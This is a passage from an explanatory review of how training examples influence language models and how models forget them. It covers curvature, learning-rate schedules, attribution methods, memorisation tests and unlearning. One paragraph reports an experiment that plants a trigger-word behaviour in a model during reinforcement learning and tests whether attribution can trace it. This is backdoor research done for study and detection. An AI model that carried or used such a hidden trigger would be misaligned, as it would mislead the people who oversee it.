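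A direction in weight space has high curvature if a small change along it would clearly worsen predictions on the training text. Later batches pull the weights back after such a change, but do little to undo changes in flat directions. Trained networks seem to have far more flat directions than high-curvature ones. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, describes the usual pattern as a large cluster of curvatures near zero and a few isolated large ones. *Towards Efficient LLMs Annealing with Principled Sample Selection* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, which has several hundred million weights, 34 directions accounted for 94.5% of the spectral energy, a measure of total curvature.

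Negative curvature, which makes an early difference grow, also occurs in large models. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) found extremely large negative curvature in OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, but the calculation was rough and used short pieces of Wikipedia text. All these measurements describe a model at one moment. The sharp directions can shift during training, so an effect that has lasted for thousands of steps may still disappear later.

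The same decay accounts for the inverse Hessian in the influence function. If nobody knows when training used an example, one can consider every possible step. In a direction with curvature λ, adding up what remains of equal displacements from 0, 1, 2 and more steps before the end gives

η · (1 + (1 − ηλ) + (1 − ηλ)² + …) = 1/λ

Wang and colleagues derive the influence function from the trajectory formula in this way, but they have to assume that the weights, the curvature and the learning rate stay constant throughout training. The influence function does not account for when an example appears, so it gives two copies of a page the same score even if one came at the start of training and the other at the end.

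### What a falling learning rate does

Developers usually raise the learning rate briefly at the start of training and then lower it. When the rate η_s is lower, new examples move the weights less, but more of each earlier example's effect survives because each later multiplier is closer to 1. In a direction with curvature λ, the share that survives is roughly exp(−λS), where S is the sum of the remaining learning rates.

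For example, suppose the learning rate falls in a straight line from 0.1 to zero over 10,000 steps and every example has an equally large gradient. In a direction with curvature 1, the example with the largest final effect comes about 316 steps before the end. Later examples moved the weights less, and the effects of earlier ones have faded more. In a direction with curvature 0.001, the first examples have the largest effect. With a constant learning rate, the last example would have the largest effect in both directions.

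Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, observed a similar pattern in models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights. They measured each finished model's loss on its own training batches, in the order of training. When the learning rate fell steadily to zero, loss was lowest on batches from shortly before the end. In runs where the rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, it was lowest on batches from before the drop.

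A low loss on a batch does not prove that the batch influenced the model. Bergsma and colleagues therefore trained ten 610-million-weight models for each of three learning-rate schedules, placing the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. The text improved code prediction most when placed where the earlier loss curve was lowest.

Developers often save their best data for the end of training, but these results suggest that the very end can be too late. *Straight to Zero* (2025) makes the same point about learning rate schedules that fall to zero, and reports that a constant rate instead makes the model fit the last batches too closely. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared four training runs, two of which had more curated data in the last 10% of training. The extra curated data helped when the rate stayed high until that point and then fell. When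 the rate followed a cosine curve, and so was already low by then, the model scored slightly worse with the extra data than without it.

The optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into steps, can also make old effects fade. AdamW, which most developers use, shrinks every weight at each step by the learning rate times a setting called weight decay. Wang and colleagues trained their language models with a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, so each step at the peak rate shrank the weights by 0.003%. At that rate, an update would fall to 37% of its original size after about 33,000 steps, even in a direction where the loss is flat. Bergsma and colleagues found that, for a given schedule, this timescale largely determines which batches the final model fits best. But early batches faded more than the shrinkage alone would predict, so they added a correction for how far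 training had progressed.

### When later examples teach the same thing

After training, the query's gradient is the only unknown in the trajectory formula. Wang and colleagues call the rest the example's data value embedding. They store a shortened version for each example and estimate the example's influence on any new query by taking the dot product of that version and the query's gradient.

To compute the embeddings, they approximate each batch's Hessian using the gradients of its examples and work backwards from the last step. If E(z) is the embedding of *z*, the result is

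E(z) = η_s ∇L(z) − η_s · Σ [∇L(z′) · ∇L(z)] E(z′)

where the sum runs over all later examples *z′*, and each gradient is the one at the step that used the example. The first term is the immediate effect of *z*. Each later example then takes away some of that effect, and it takes away more if its gradient is similar to that of *z*.

Suppose a page appears many times, its gradient always has length 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The last copy has an embedding of length 0.1. The copy before it has 0.1 − 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the one before that has 0.081. A copy with 50 others after it keeps about 0.5% of its immediate effect, the same as in a direction with curvature 1, because the copies create that curvature. A later example whose gradient is perpendicular to the page's doesn't shorten the embedding. In a real run, the page's gradient would shrink as the model learned it, so the decline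 would be slower.

Wang and colleagues distinguish forgetting from an example's loss of influence to later examples that repeat its information. The first page to give the Moon's diameter may have taught the model the fact, and later pages reinforce it even as they take over the first page's influence. A page whose information never comes up again keeps more of its influence. Among identical pages in this example, the one that happened to come last gets the highest score, so the scores are an awkward basis for paying the pages' authors.

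Simpler methods such as TracIn cannot detect this takeover because, as *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) explains, they leave out the product that carries an early effect through the later steps.

### Three phases in Pythia-410M

Wang and colleagues used the embeddings to study how a batch's influence depends on when it appears in training. They trained Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million weights, on 1% of the Pile and estimated each batch's average influence on the final model's loss on held-out text. Influence was very high for about the first 2,000 steps, less than 4% of the run. It then fell, stayed low through the early and middle parts of training, and rose gradually towards the end.

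They explain the early peak by the size of the gradients, which start large and soon shrink. The first batches therefore move the weights a long way, and later training erases little of that movement because the small gradients imply low curvature. After the first phase, gradients change more slowly, so batches from the middle of the run have about the same immediate effect as later ones. However, more examples follow the middle batches and weaken their influence.

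A training experiment by Wang and colleagues gives this account some support. They trained the model with a method that picks the more useful half of each set of candidate examples, and varied when they applied it. Using the method only in the first phase gave about half the improvement of using it throughout. Using it in the first 2,000 steps and again after step 20,000 gave 96% of the full improvement.

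Wang and colleagues found the same three phases in GPT-2, both on the Pile and on a smaller collection of Wikipedia articles. But the late rise did not appear when they continued training an already trained GPT-2 model on the Pile. They also divided every score by the learning rate at that training step. The rate fell for most of the run, so the actual influence of late batches rose less than the scores did, and may not have risen at all.

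Another weakness of the formula is that it assumes plain gradient steps. Wang and colleagues trained their language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to set a separate step size for each weight. An example therefore also affects later steps through those averages. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of the formula for AdamW and compares both versions with the results of actually removing examples. The table gives the rank correlations, which varied with the learning rate.

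| Model and training | Original formula | AdamW version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.37–0.48 | 0.73–0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.16–0.33 | 0.28–0.67 |

In tests on small image classifiers, Deng and colleagues found that even the corrected version became less accurate at higher learning rates and when more training steps remained. The estimates are therefore likely to be least reliable for the earliest batches, where Wang and colleagues report the highest influence.

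In the largest later study, *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) analysed 18 complete pretraining runs of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. They defined an example's contribution as how much its update reduces the squared distance between the current weights and the final ones. In the model with 1.4 billion weights, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000, in the part of training where Wang and colleagues found low influence. Near the end, 8–10% of examples moved the weights away from their final values, compared with at most about 1% for most of the first 70,000 steps.

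This does not refute the three phases, because the two studies measure different things. An update can bring the weights closer to their final values even if later training would have made the same progress without it, and the distance measure counts that update in full. Still, the evidence for the three phases comes from fairly small models and short runs. The selection experiment suggests that the first steps matter a great deal, while the late rise seems to depend on the setup.

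### Influence that changes sign

Trajectory-specific influence gives each use of an example a single score for its effect on the final model. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, instead measured how examples influenced one another at many checkpoints. Around each checkpoint, they sampled many slightly different sets of weights and recorded whether the losses on two examples rose and fell together. If the losses did, emphasizing one example more in training at that stage should also lower the loss on the other.

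Lee and colleagues first used a small network that learns the features of animals and plants. It learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. During the first stage, the dog example helps the network learn about sparrows, because both are animals. During the second, it hinders that learning, because the network now has to learn how sparrows differ from dogs. When they retrained the network without the dog example, they found the same reversal. They also removed examples for only short periods, and the loss changed most when the removal coincided with the peak in measured influence.

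In Lee and colleagues' theory, influence peaks while an ability is forming because some of the sampled weights then have the ability and others lack it. Let *p* be the share that have it, and suppose the ability lowers the loss on one example by *a* and on another by *b*. This variation adds p(1 − p)ab to the covariance of the two losses, which measures how closely they move together. The added term is ab/4 when *p* is one half, and zero before the ability appears and after it is complete. If the ability lowers one loss and raises the other, the term is negative and the influence may change sign. The theory describes an idealised form of Bayesian learning, and they acknowledge that there is still a gap between it and ordinary gradient training.

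Pythia models showed similar changes. Very early in training, learning to predict opening brackets improved the prediction of closing brackets, and vice versa, but each soon began to hinder the other as the models learned to distinguish them. Influence also changed between tokens in induction patterns, where a model predicts that a repeated sequence will continue as it did earlier in the text. This influence grew from around step 128 over the next 30,000 steps, then declined. In a separate experiment, giving these patterns more weight just as the ability began to form sped up its development much more than doing so earlier.

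A method that adds up an example's effects over the whole training run can miss these changes, because help at one stage and harm at another may cancel out. The total might give the correct net effect without showing that the example was crucial to forming an ability.

These shifts help explain why an example's past contribution is a poor guide to its present value, as Matlin and colleagues argued in November 2026. They define the value of a change to the data as the resulting change in some measure of performance, given the current checkpoint and training mixture and the remaining training budget. That value can rise as well as fall. For example, a page of calculus that once had no effect might become useful after the model has learned arithmetic.

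Their position paper reports no new experiments, but other results are consistent with its argument. The induction experiment shows that the same extra emphasis can have a larger effect at one point in training than at another. Nishida and colleagues found that literary text contributed relatively more early in pretraining, while scientific and technical text contributed relatively more later. This pattern was broadly consistent across their models. Matlin and colleagues caution that movement towards the final weights does not by itself prove that a model is gaining a particular ability.

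### When the model generates its own training data

So far, removing an example has left the rest of the training data unchanged. In reinforcement learning, which developers use after pretraining to improve language models, removing an example also changes the data used later in training. The model generates answers, called rollouts, and a program or another model gives each a reward. Training then updates the weights to make highly rewarded answers more probable, and the updated model generates the next round of answers.

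*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to measure an example's effect. In replay, the altered learner trains on the later data recorded in the original run, while in an intervention it generates its own.

Suppose a model gives a brief answer half the time and a long one otherwise, and every answer earns a reward. Each brief answer raises the probability of brief answers by 0.2, and each long one lowers it by 0.2. The first answer is brief, so the probability rises to 0.7. The second answer then has a 0.7 chance of being brief, which would raise the probability to 0.9, and a 0.3 chance of being long, which would return it to 0.5. The average result is 0.78. If the model had not learned from its first answer, the average would have been 0.5, so the full effect of that answer is 0.28. Replay keeps the second answer fixed and gives an effect of only 0.2, whether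 that answer was brief or long. It leaves out the 0.08 that comes from the first answer making a brief second answer more likely.

Rege shows with an example that the two measures can have opposite signs. This might happen when a bad strategy earns a lucky reward. On recorded data, the reward only pushes the model towards that strategy. In a live run, it might also lead the model to try the strategy more often, fail, and learn to stop.

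Rege proves that replay results do not in general determine the full effect, even if one knows them for every possible sequence of later data. But if the learner influences later data only through its choice of actions, and the probabilities of those choices are known, one can reweight the recorded data to estimate what the altered learner would have collected. This requires that the original learner sometimes made the same choices.

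Replay also needs a record of the rollouts. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) notes that developers typically discard rollouts after each round of updates.

How much the changed data matter in practice is a separate question, which Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, investigated. They extended the trajectory formula to reinforcement learning. With *b* for the batch size and δ_start for the displacement of the weights at the start of a round, each step in a later round gives

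new displacement = (I − (η/b) · H) · δ + B · δ_start

The first term is the familiar decay. In the second term, the matrix B describes how the gradient step changes when the weights that generated the round's data change.

Liu and colleagues tested the formula on two simulated robots over two rounds of training, and let the altered learner collect new data when they retrained it. The linear datamodeling scores were 0.192 and 0.218 with the second term, and 0.191 and 0.218 without it. Accounting for the changed data made almost no difference to the predictions, but such changes have little time to build up over two rounds. The low scores mean that most of the variation in the actual effects remained unexplained. In a simulated landing task, Liu and colleagues found data that seemed harmful over a few rounds but was beneficial over more.

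*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether attribution methods could find the cause of a behaviour planted in a language model during reinforcement learning. Nautiyal trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to respond to one made-up word with another. Brief supervised training introduced the link, and extra rewards early in reinforcement learning strengthened it. There was a real cause to find, because in a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the specially rewarded rollouts had made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less frequent, while removing the same number of other rollouts had made no difference.

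The attribution methods mostly identified the training steps at which the model was learning something. Within those steps, they did no better than chance at finding the responsible rollouts. Across all steps, they picked the responsible rollouts more than four times as often as chance, but ranking steps by the size of their gradients, with no reference to the behaviour, did about as well.

Nautiyal also scored individual answers newly generated from a saved checkpoint. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in three training runs with identical settings. When Nautiyal generated another set of answers from the second run's model, the method's score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. The gradients of the made-up word pointed consistently towards the planted behaviour in all three runs, so attribution may work better on individual tokens than on whole answers.

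## How fast models forget examples they memorised

The trajectory formula estimates how an example's effect on the weights fades. A more direct approach is to keep testing the model, as training continues, for signs that it trained on the example. These tests can use privacy attacks, which are procedures for finding out from a model what its training data contained. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) defines an example as forgotten if, *k* steps after training last used it, a given privacy attack succeeds no more often than a given rate α. If the attack guesses whether the model trained on an example, α might be 50%, the success rate of a coin toss.

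The definition depends on the attack, so a trace of an example may remain even if the attack fails. It also counts an example that the model never memorised as forgotten immediately. Jagielski and colleagues therefore worked mainly with examples that a model has to memorise to get right.

### Membership tests and canaries

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given example was in the training set. The simplest version checks for a low loss on the example. But an easy example can have a low loss even if the model never trained on it, so better versions compare the model with others that didn't train on the example.

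A canary is an artificial text that an experimenter draws at random from a large set of possible texts and plants in the training data. After training, the experimenter ranks the whole set by the model's loss, from lowest to highest, and calculates

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted canary)

With 1,024 possible canaries, the exposure is 10 if the planted canary ranks first. It is 1 if the planted canary ranks 512th, about where a canary the model never saw would typically rank. Each extra point halves the number of guesses needed to find the canary.

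Jagielski and colleagues used these tests in two designs. In one, they trained a model on ordinary data, injected the test examples at a single point, and went back to ordinary data. This resembles pretraining, where most documents appear once or a few times. In the other, they included the test examples from the start and withdrew them after many steps, much as fine-tuning continues without the pretraining data.

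Researchers injected examples ten times into the training of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The membership test's precision, the share of its positive guesses that were correct, stayed very high for several passes through the data. It fell to roughly 65% after ten passes, or about 50,000 steps. The researchers also trained a speech recogniser on LibriSpeech, a set of recorded speech, adding computer-spoken strings of random words as canaries and withdrawing them after 50,000 steps. Exposure, which measures how easy the canaries are to guess, fell from 14.0 to 5.6 over the next 10,000 steps, making them about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps it was about 2, only slightly above the level for canaries the model had not been trained on.

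The language model in the study had 110 million weights and made one pass through a corpus of web text. Its canaries were strings of random tokens, with up to 100 copies of each in a single batch. Exposure reached only about 2 and returned to the level of random guessing within 10,000 steps, in a run of 83,000.

Whether the image classifier seemed to have forgotten the injected examples also depended on the test. About 20,000 steps after the injection, the membership test still had a precision of about 70%, although the classifier's accuracy on those examples had levelled off, which would suggest that it had forgotten them.

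### When forgetting fails

Jagielski and colleagues describe two cases in which a trace never disappears. In one, they used *k*-means, an algorithm that sorts data points into a fixed number of groups, each around its own centre. They drew points from three clusters, centred at −1, 0.03 and 1, but allowed only two groups, so the middle cluster had to join one of its neighbours.

The algorithm first receives ten points from each outer cluster, which puts the boundary between the groups near 0. The middle cluster arrives later and mostly falls to the right of the boundary, so it joins the right-hand group. If the early data also include a single point at −0.01, that point joins the left-hand group and moves its centre from −1 to about −0.91, which moves the boundary to about 0.045. Most of the middle cluster then falls to the left of the boundary and joins the left-hand group instead. Its points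 move the left-hand centre much further to the right, so more data of the same kind only reinforce this grouping. After 300 later points, a test could still tell with 97% accuracy whether the early point had been included.

In the other case, the attacker knows all the other data, their order and every random choice, so they can rerun the training with and without the example and see which result matches the model. In the earlier model that moves halfway towards each number, every later step halves an example's effect but never reduces it to zero. Jagielski and colleagues prove that two such runs differing in one example never end with the same weights. In practice, their attack on a small image classifier was still 97% accurate after dozens of further passes through the data. They attribute the errors to slight unpredictability in the processor's arithmetic.

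An attacker who doesn't know which examples came later in training has to distinguish the remaining effect of the memorised example from the variation those later examples cause. Jagielski and colleagues therefore propose that randomness in training causes forgetting. For a model that estimates a mean from random draws, they prove an upper limit on how well anyone can tell apart two runs that differ only in one early example. The limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of later steps, and is higher for more unusual examples.

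Whether a model has "forgotten" something depends partly on what the tester knows. A novelist testing from outside might find no trace of a book, while a developer with complete records could rerun training without it and show that the weights come out different. But different weights alone would not give the novelist much of a claim, because rerunning training can reveal differences far too small to affect anything the model writes.

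### Repetition, difficulty and learning rate

Repetition had the clearest effect on the rate of forgetting. Examples injected ten times into the image classifier's training were easier to detect 20,000 steps later than examples injected once were after 200 steps. The classifier also forgot easy examples almost immediately and difficult ones more slowly.

When Jagielski and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value after 60 passes, models remembered examples injected just before the cut for much longer than those injected just after, as the trajectory formula predicts. Model size made little difference, except that the largest classifier forgot difficult examples more slowly. The researchers suggest that even the smallest classifier may already have been large enough to memorise a great deal.

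Size has had a more consistent effect in language models. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models of various sizes on a 103-million-token collection of Wikipedia articles. They interrupted training to show a model a held-out set of text once, then continued without it. They measured memory of this text by how often the model's top guess for the next token was right. This share fell quickly, then levelled off at what they call the forgetting baseline, which was higher in larger models.

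A model that had never seen the held-out text would also guess many of its tokens correctly, and a larger model would guess more, so the baseline partly measures general ability. Some of it also seems to be memory, because showing a model the text several times raised the baseline by about one percentage point. Spacing out the repetitions made almost no difference.

### Forgetting in larger language models

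To separate memory from general ability, researchers need to know how well the model would have predicted a text without training on it. Lesci and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, estimated this for the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion weights, using a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

memorisation = (improvement on trained texts) − (improvement on held-out texts)

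One method measures memorisation by subtracting a model's improvement on held-out texts from its improvement on texts it trained on. Improvement is the rise in log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a text, since just before the model trained on the second group. If the improvement is 12 for the trained texts and 9 for the held-out ones, general progress accounts for 9 of the 12 points and memorisation for 3. The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither.

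Lesci and colleagues followed about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones through 96 checkpoints. The models memorised new text more strongly early in training, when the learning rate was high, but much of that memory then faded. On average, the remaining effect levelled off about 25,000 steps after the models trained on a sequence. Larger models retained more, and the smallest retained nothing detectable. At the end of the first pass through the data, many groups of sequences had left no statistically significant trace, and the most recently used groups had left the strongest traces.

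Controlled experiments by Wei and colleagues support this. Models trained on inserted texts only in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end. A model trained on the same texts only in the last quarter memorised more of them, and reproduced more, than one trained on them throughout. Checkpoints from the middle of training show that models memorised the texts, then forgot them once the copies stopped. Models with 8 billion weights also memorised texts after fewer repetitions than models with 1 billion.

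Forgetting may also help explain why the same number of copies has a weaker effect on a model trained on a larger corpus. If four copies of a text fall at random points in training, on average a fifth of the training comes after the last one. That is 20 billion tokens in a run of 100 billion, but 100 billion in a run of 500 billion. The gaps between copies are also five times as long in the larger run.

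*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, September 2026) investigated why models need repetition to memorise some texts but not others. The study compared passages that Pythia models could reproduce, some with more than five copies in the corpus and some with five or fewer, with passages they could not. At successive checkpoints, the researchers simulated a training step and measured whether the rest of the batch pushed the weights towards or away from predicting each passage.

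For the passages with many copies, other training data increasingly pushed the weights away from memorising them, mainly in the model's lower layers, but repetition kept reversing this. For rare passages, the effect of other data was close to zero on average, so a few exposures could be enough to keep them memorised. Other data and weight decay both did less damage in larger models, which fits the finding that larger models forget less. These results come from only 32 passages of each kind, and Eichin and colleagues had to estimate part of the optimizer's state.

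The rare passages may also have been easier to learn. Their average loss was already below that of the comparison passages by about step 1,000 of 143,000, before training would have reached most of them. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) found that many such passages are legal or religious texts, and suggest that models learn the small differences between versions. A passage with few exact copies can therefore have many near-identical versions in the corpus. These versions don't fully explain the memorisation, however, because the study also found that rare passages with more near-identical matches were no more likely to be memorised.

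### Does the order of the training data matter?

The recency effect seems to contradict an earlier study of the same models. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) expected models to memorise later data more. To test this, they prompted models with the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and counted a sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 tokens exactly. They then compared the number of memorised sequences in each batch with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant rate. The fit was extremely good, and they concluded that training order had little effect on memorisation.

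Later studies of the same models reached a different conclusion. The table compares them with Wei and colleagues' experiment.

| Study | Measure of memory | Effect of coming later |
|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues, 2023 | Exact reproduction of 32 tokens | None visible |
| Lesci and colleagues | Gain in likelihood over held-out text | Stronger memory |
| Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* | Correlation between likelihood and training order | Slightly higher likelihood |
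| Wei and colleagues | Several, including reproduction | Stronger memory |

Lesci and colleagues suggest that the disagreement comes from the different measures and statistical methods. Part of the explanation is probably that likelihood can reveal effects too weak to show up in a test of exact reproduction, which a model fails if it gets one token wrong. That test is also fragile. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10–20% of the passages they took from a published list of sequences that Pythia had memorised, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

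But the choice between likelihood and reproduction cannot be the whole explanation, because Wei and colleagues found a recency effect with reproduction too. Their experiment also differed in that they controlled when the model saw every copy. Prashanth and colleagues found that most memorised sequences in Pythia's training data have at least six copies. The same holds after near-duplicate documents are removed, because a software licence or a prayer can appear inside many otherwise different documents. The model may see such a text at several points in training, so a copy in an early batch may count as memorised because of another copy near the end.

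In the 12-billion-parameter model, only about 11% of the memorised sequences had few copies and did not follow a simple repeating or counting pattern. Even if such sequences were twice as common in late batches as in early ones, the total number of memorised sequences would rise by less than a tenth.

The Poisson comparison would easily miss a rise of that size, because it uses only how often each count occurs, not the order of the batches. If the expected number of memorised sequences per batch rose steadily from 9 at the start of training to 11 at the end, the variance of the counts would be about 10.3, compared with 10 if the expected number stayed at 10. The good fit therefore rules out a large effect of order on the total, but not a moderate effect on texts that the model saw only once or twice.

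Stella Biderman, one of the Pythia study's two lead authors, now accepts the recency effect. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write that later work with refined methods confirmed the original hypothesis. They add that recency and repetition do not explain everything, since some evidence suggests that models take in new text most readily 10–20% of the way through training.

Jagielski and colleagues found that their language model forgot canaries injected 10% of the way through training about as fast as those injected 50% of the way through. The forgetting baseline in Tirumala and colleagues' experiment was also about the same for different insertion points. Both results concern what happens over a long period after the last exposure, so they don't rule out an effect of order. If every text fades at the same speed, the latest ones will still be the best remembered when training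 stops.

Training order can have a tiny effect on how likely a model finds an individual text. Kuditipudi and colleagues, who use training order to test whether one model derives from another, report correlations between likelihood and order of only 0.001 to 0.1, so order accounts for at most about 1% of the variation. Over many texts, however, the effect can remain detectable for a very long time. Using 256 million tokens of training text, they could still detect the order of a 7-billion-weight OLMo model's first pass through its data after it had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens. Most individual texts might therefore count as forgotten under Jagielski and colleagues' definition while the group remains detectable.

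### Losing the wording and losing the content

A model can forget the wording of a text but keep what it learned from it. Wei and colleagues studied the difference by adding made-up biographies to the training data that gave details such as a birthplace, a university and an email address. Some models saw exact copies of each biography, while others saw only reworded versions. The models trained on reworded versions could supply the personal details, so they had learned more than a fixed string of words. When the prompt gave only a person's name, an 8-billion-weight model trained on many reworded versions did better than one trained on exact copies.

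Exact copies seem to tie the details more closely to the surrounding words. With 16 copies, an 8-billion-weight model could supply missing details almost perfectly if the prompt included most of the biography, but did much worse with just the name. A model that fails on one kind of prompt may therefore still remember the details, and fine-tuning can sometimes restore recall that seemed lost. Rewording did not always produce usable knowledge, however, as models trained on paraphrased exam questions still failed to answer the originals.

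Content can fade too if nothing else in the corpus repeats it. The biographies were among the texts that models forgot after seeing them only in the first quarter of training. Nothing else repeats the plumber's phone number either, whereas new pages keep repeating the Moon's diameter. Common facts may also take a long time to become usable. The 2023 Pythia study by Biderman and colleagues compared accuracy on trivia questions with how often the relevant names had appeared in training. A correlation emerged only after about 65,000 of the 143,000 steps, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion weights.

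Eichin and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can lose memorised wording without much damage to its general ability. In a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, they set to zero a very small share of the weights, chosen for their role in learning the memorised passages. The model then reproduced almost none of those passages, while its loss on comparison texts changed by less than 0.1. However, they deliberately altered a finished model rather than observing natural forgetting, and the effects on its other abilities are unclear.

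The distinction also helps reconcile forgetting with the influence of early data. Wang and colleagues estimated that the first few percent of batches had the greatest influence on how well Pythia-410M predicted held-out text, yet models are most likely to forget the wording of early texts. Both can be true if models mainly learn general patterns of language from early text and keep using them as training continues. Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive texts early in training to reduce memorisation. A developer who did this with copyrighted books might remove most signs of their wording while keeping much of what the model learned from them.

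## What fine-tuning, unlearning and distillation leave behind

Forgetting continues after pretraining. Developers fine-tune a model, sometimes try to remove particular data from it, and often use its outputs to train other models. Any of these steps can change what a model writes while leaving much of what its weights contain intact, so a text may still affect the model even when tests of its outputs no longer detect the effect.

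### Suppression and erasure

Suppression means that a model no longer shows something in its ordinary outputs. Erasure means that its weights no longer hold it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define erasure with a fact that is almost impossible to guess: whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. Suppose the answer had been 1949, and the training data had said so. If a procedure really erases the fact, the weights it produces should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. With Y for the answer and U(θ) for the weights after the procedure, the condition is

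I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Testing directly whether a model still depends on particular data would require retraining it without that data, so researchers look for indirect signs. They examine the model's internal activity, or train it a little more and see whether the removed knowledge returns. The results often fall between complete removal and full recoverability. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey from July 2026, adds a middle level for knowledge that is weaker but still partly recoverable.

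### Two speeds of forgetting in an artificial grammar

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) tracks suppression and erasure separately. The study used an artificial grammar that replaces one hidden symbol with a pair of symbols, replaces each of those with another pair, and continues until it has a string of 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six valid expansions, which work like synonyms. The researchers trained a model on the full grammar, then removed three expansions for each symbol and fine-tuned the model on strings that used only the other three.

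The deleted expansions soon fell from about half of all expansions in the model's output to almost none. But the model could still interpret them. When the earlier part of a string used deleted expansions, the model predicted the next token nearly as well as the grammar allows, and its internal representations of deleted and surviving synonyms remained almost identical. Prediction accuracy and the similarity between representations declined only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

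Luo and colleagues explain the gap by how training steps add up. Their optimizer, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. Over *t* steps, a weight moves about ηt if the steps all push the same way, but only about η√t if they push in random directions. With a learning rate of 0.0001, moving a weight by 0.01 therefore takes about 100 steps in a consistent direction or about 10,000 in random directions. At a tenth of that learning rate, it takes about 1,000 or 1,000,000 steps.

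The experiments matched this pattern. Across a tenfold range of learning rates η, the time to suppression was proportional to 1/η and the time to representational change to 1/η². This suggests that fine-tuning directly pushes the deleted expansions out of the output but damages the underlying knowledge only as a side effect, through accumulated noise. Luo and colleagues also changed the loss so that it stopped penalising tokens that were already very improbable. The output settled, but the representations decayed on the same schedule. Weight decay could make the representations fade sooner, while a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights could preserve them.

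They found a similar but much shorter delay in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped producing French well within 100 steps, but its representations of French began to deteriorate only after about 100. The model recovered French at once if French text returned to the training data before that point, but relearned it much less easily if the text returned later. In two existing code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, the delay appeared only in some cases. Also, the grammar experiment only narrowed the training data, whereas fine-tuning often teaches something new.

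### When fine-tuning causes forgetting at all

Fine-tuning need not even suppress old abilities. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) find that suppression depends largely on spare capacity, the learning rate and whether training includes anything that protects old abilities. They trained models with 6 million weights on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model first trained on 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish with little damage to its English. After 17,000 tokens per weight, a model had close to no spare capacity and could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other.

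A lower learning rate reduced forgetting but required more steps. Replay worked better. In this method, the model generates text before fine-tuning, and training then penalises any change in its predictions on that text. Replay almost eliminated forgetting when Marek and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, a language for designing computer chips. But they measured forgetting by average loss and benchmark scores, which are poor measures of whether the model still remembers a particular book.

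Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, looked at individual questions instead, because learning one fact does not make up for losing another. They compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions on 12 benchmarks, counted the questions that went from right to wrong, and subtracted an estimate of how many would do so through guessing. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with larger losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. The true losses may be smaller, because the correction assumes that lucky guesses are no more likely than other right answers to turn wrong, but a model that had to guess at a question once will often have to guess again. Harmon and colleagues also point out that a wrong answer may only mean that the model has become harder to prompt.

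Predicting which facts a model will retain after fine-tuning is difficult. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, measured how small changes to a model's weights affected its preference for the right answer over the best alternative. Their approximation predicted the effects of further small changes with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five predictions about forgetting based on it failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact required a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had tested. They could still set reliable upper limits on the chance of forgetting, but only for facts whose sensitivity to the weights changed little during the run. Influence functions also rely on a local approximation, so an accurate influence score may poorly predict whether the dependence will survive the next round of fine-tuning.

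### Books that reappear after fine-tuning

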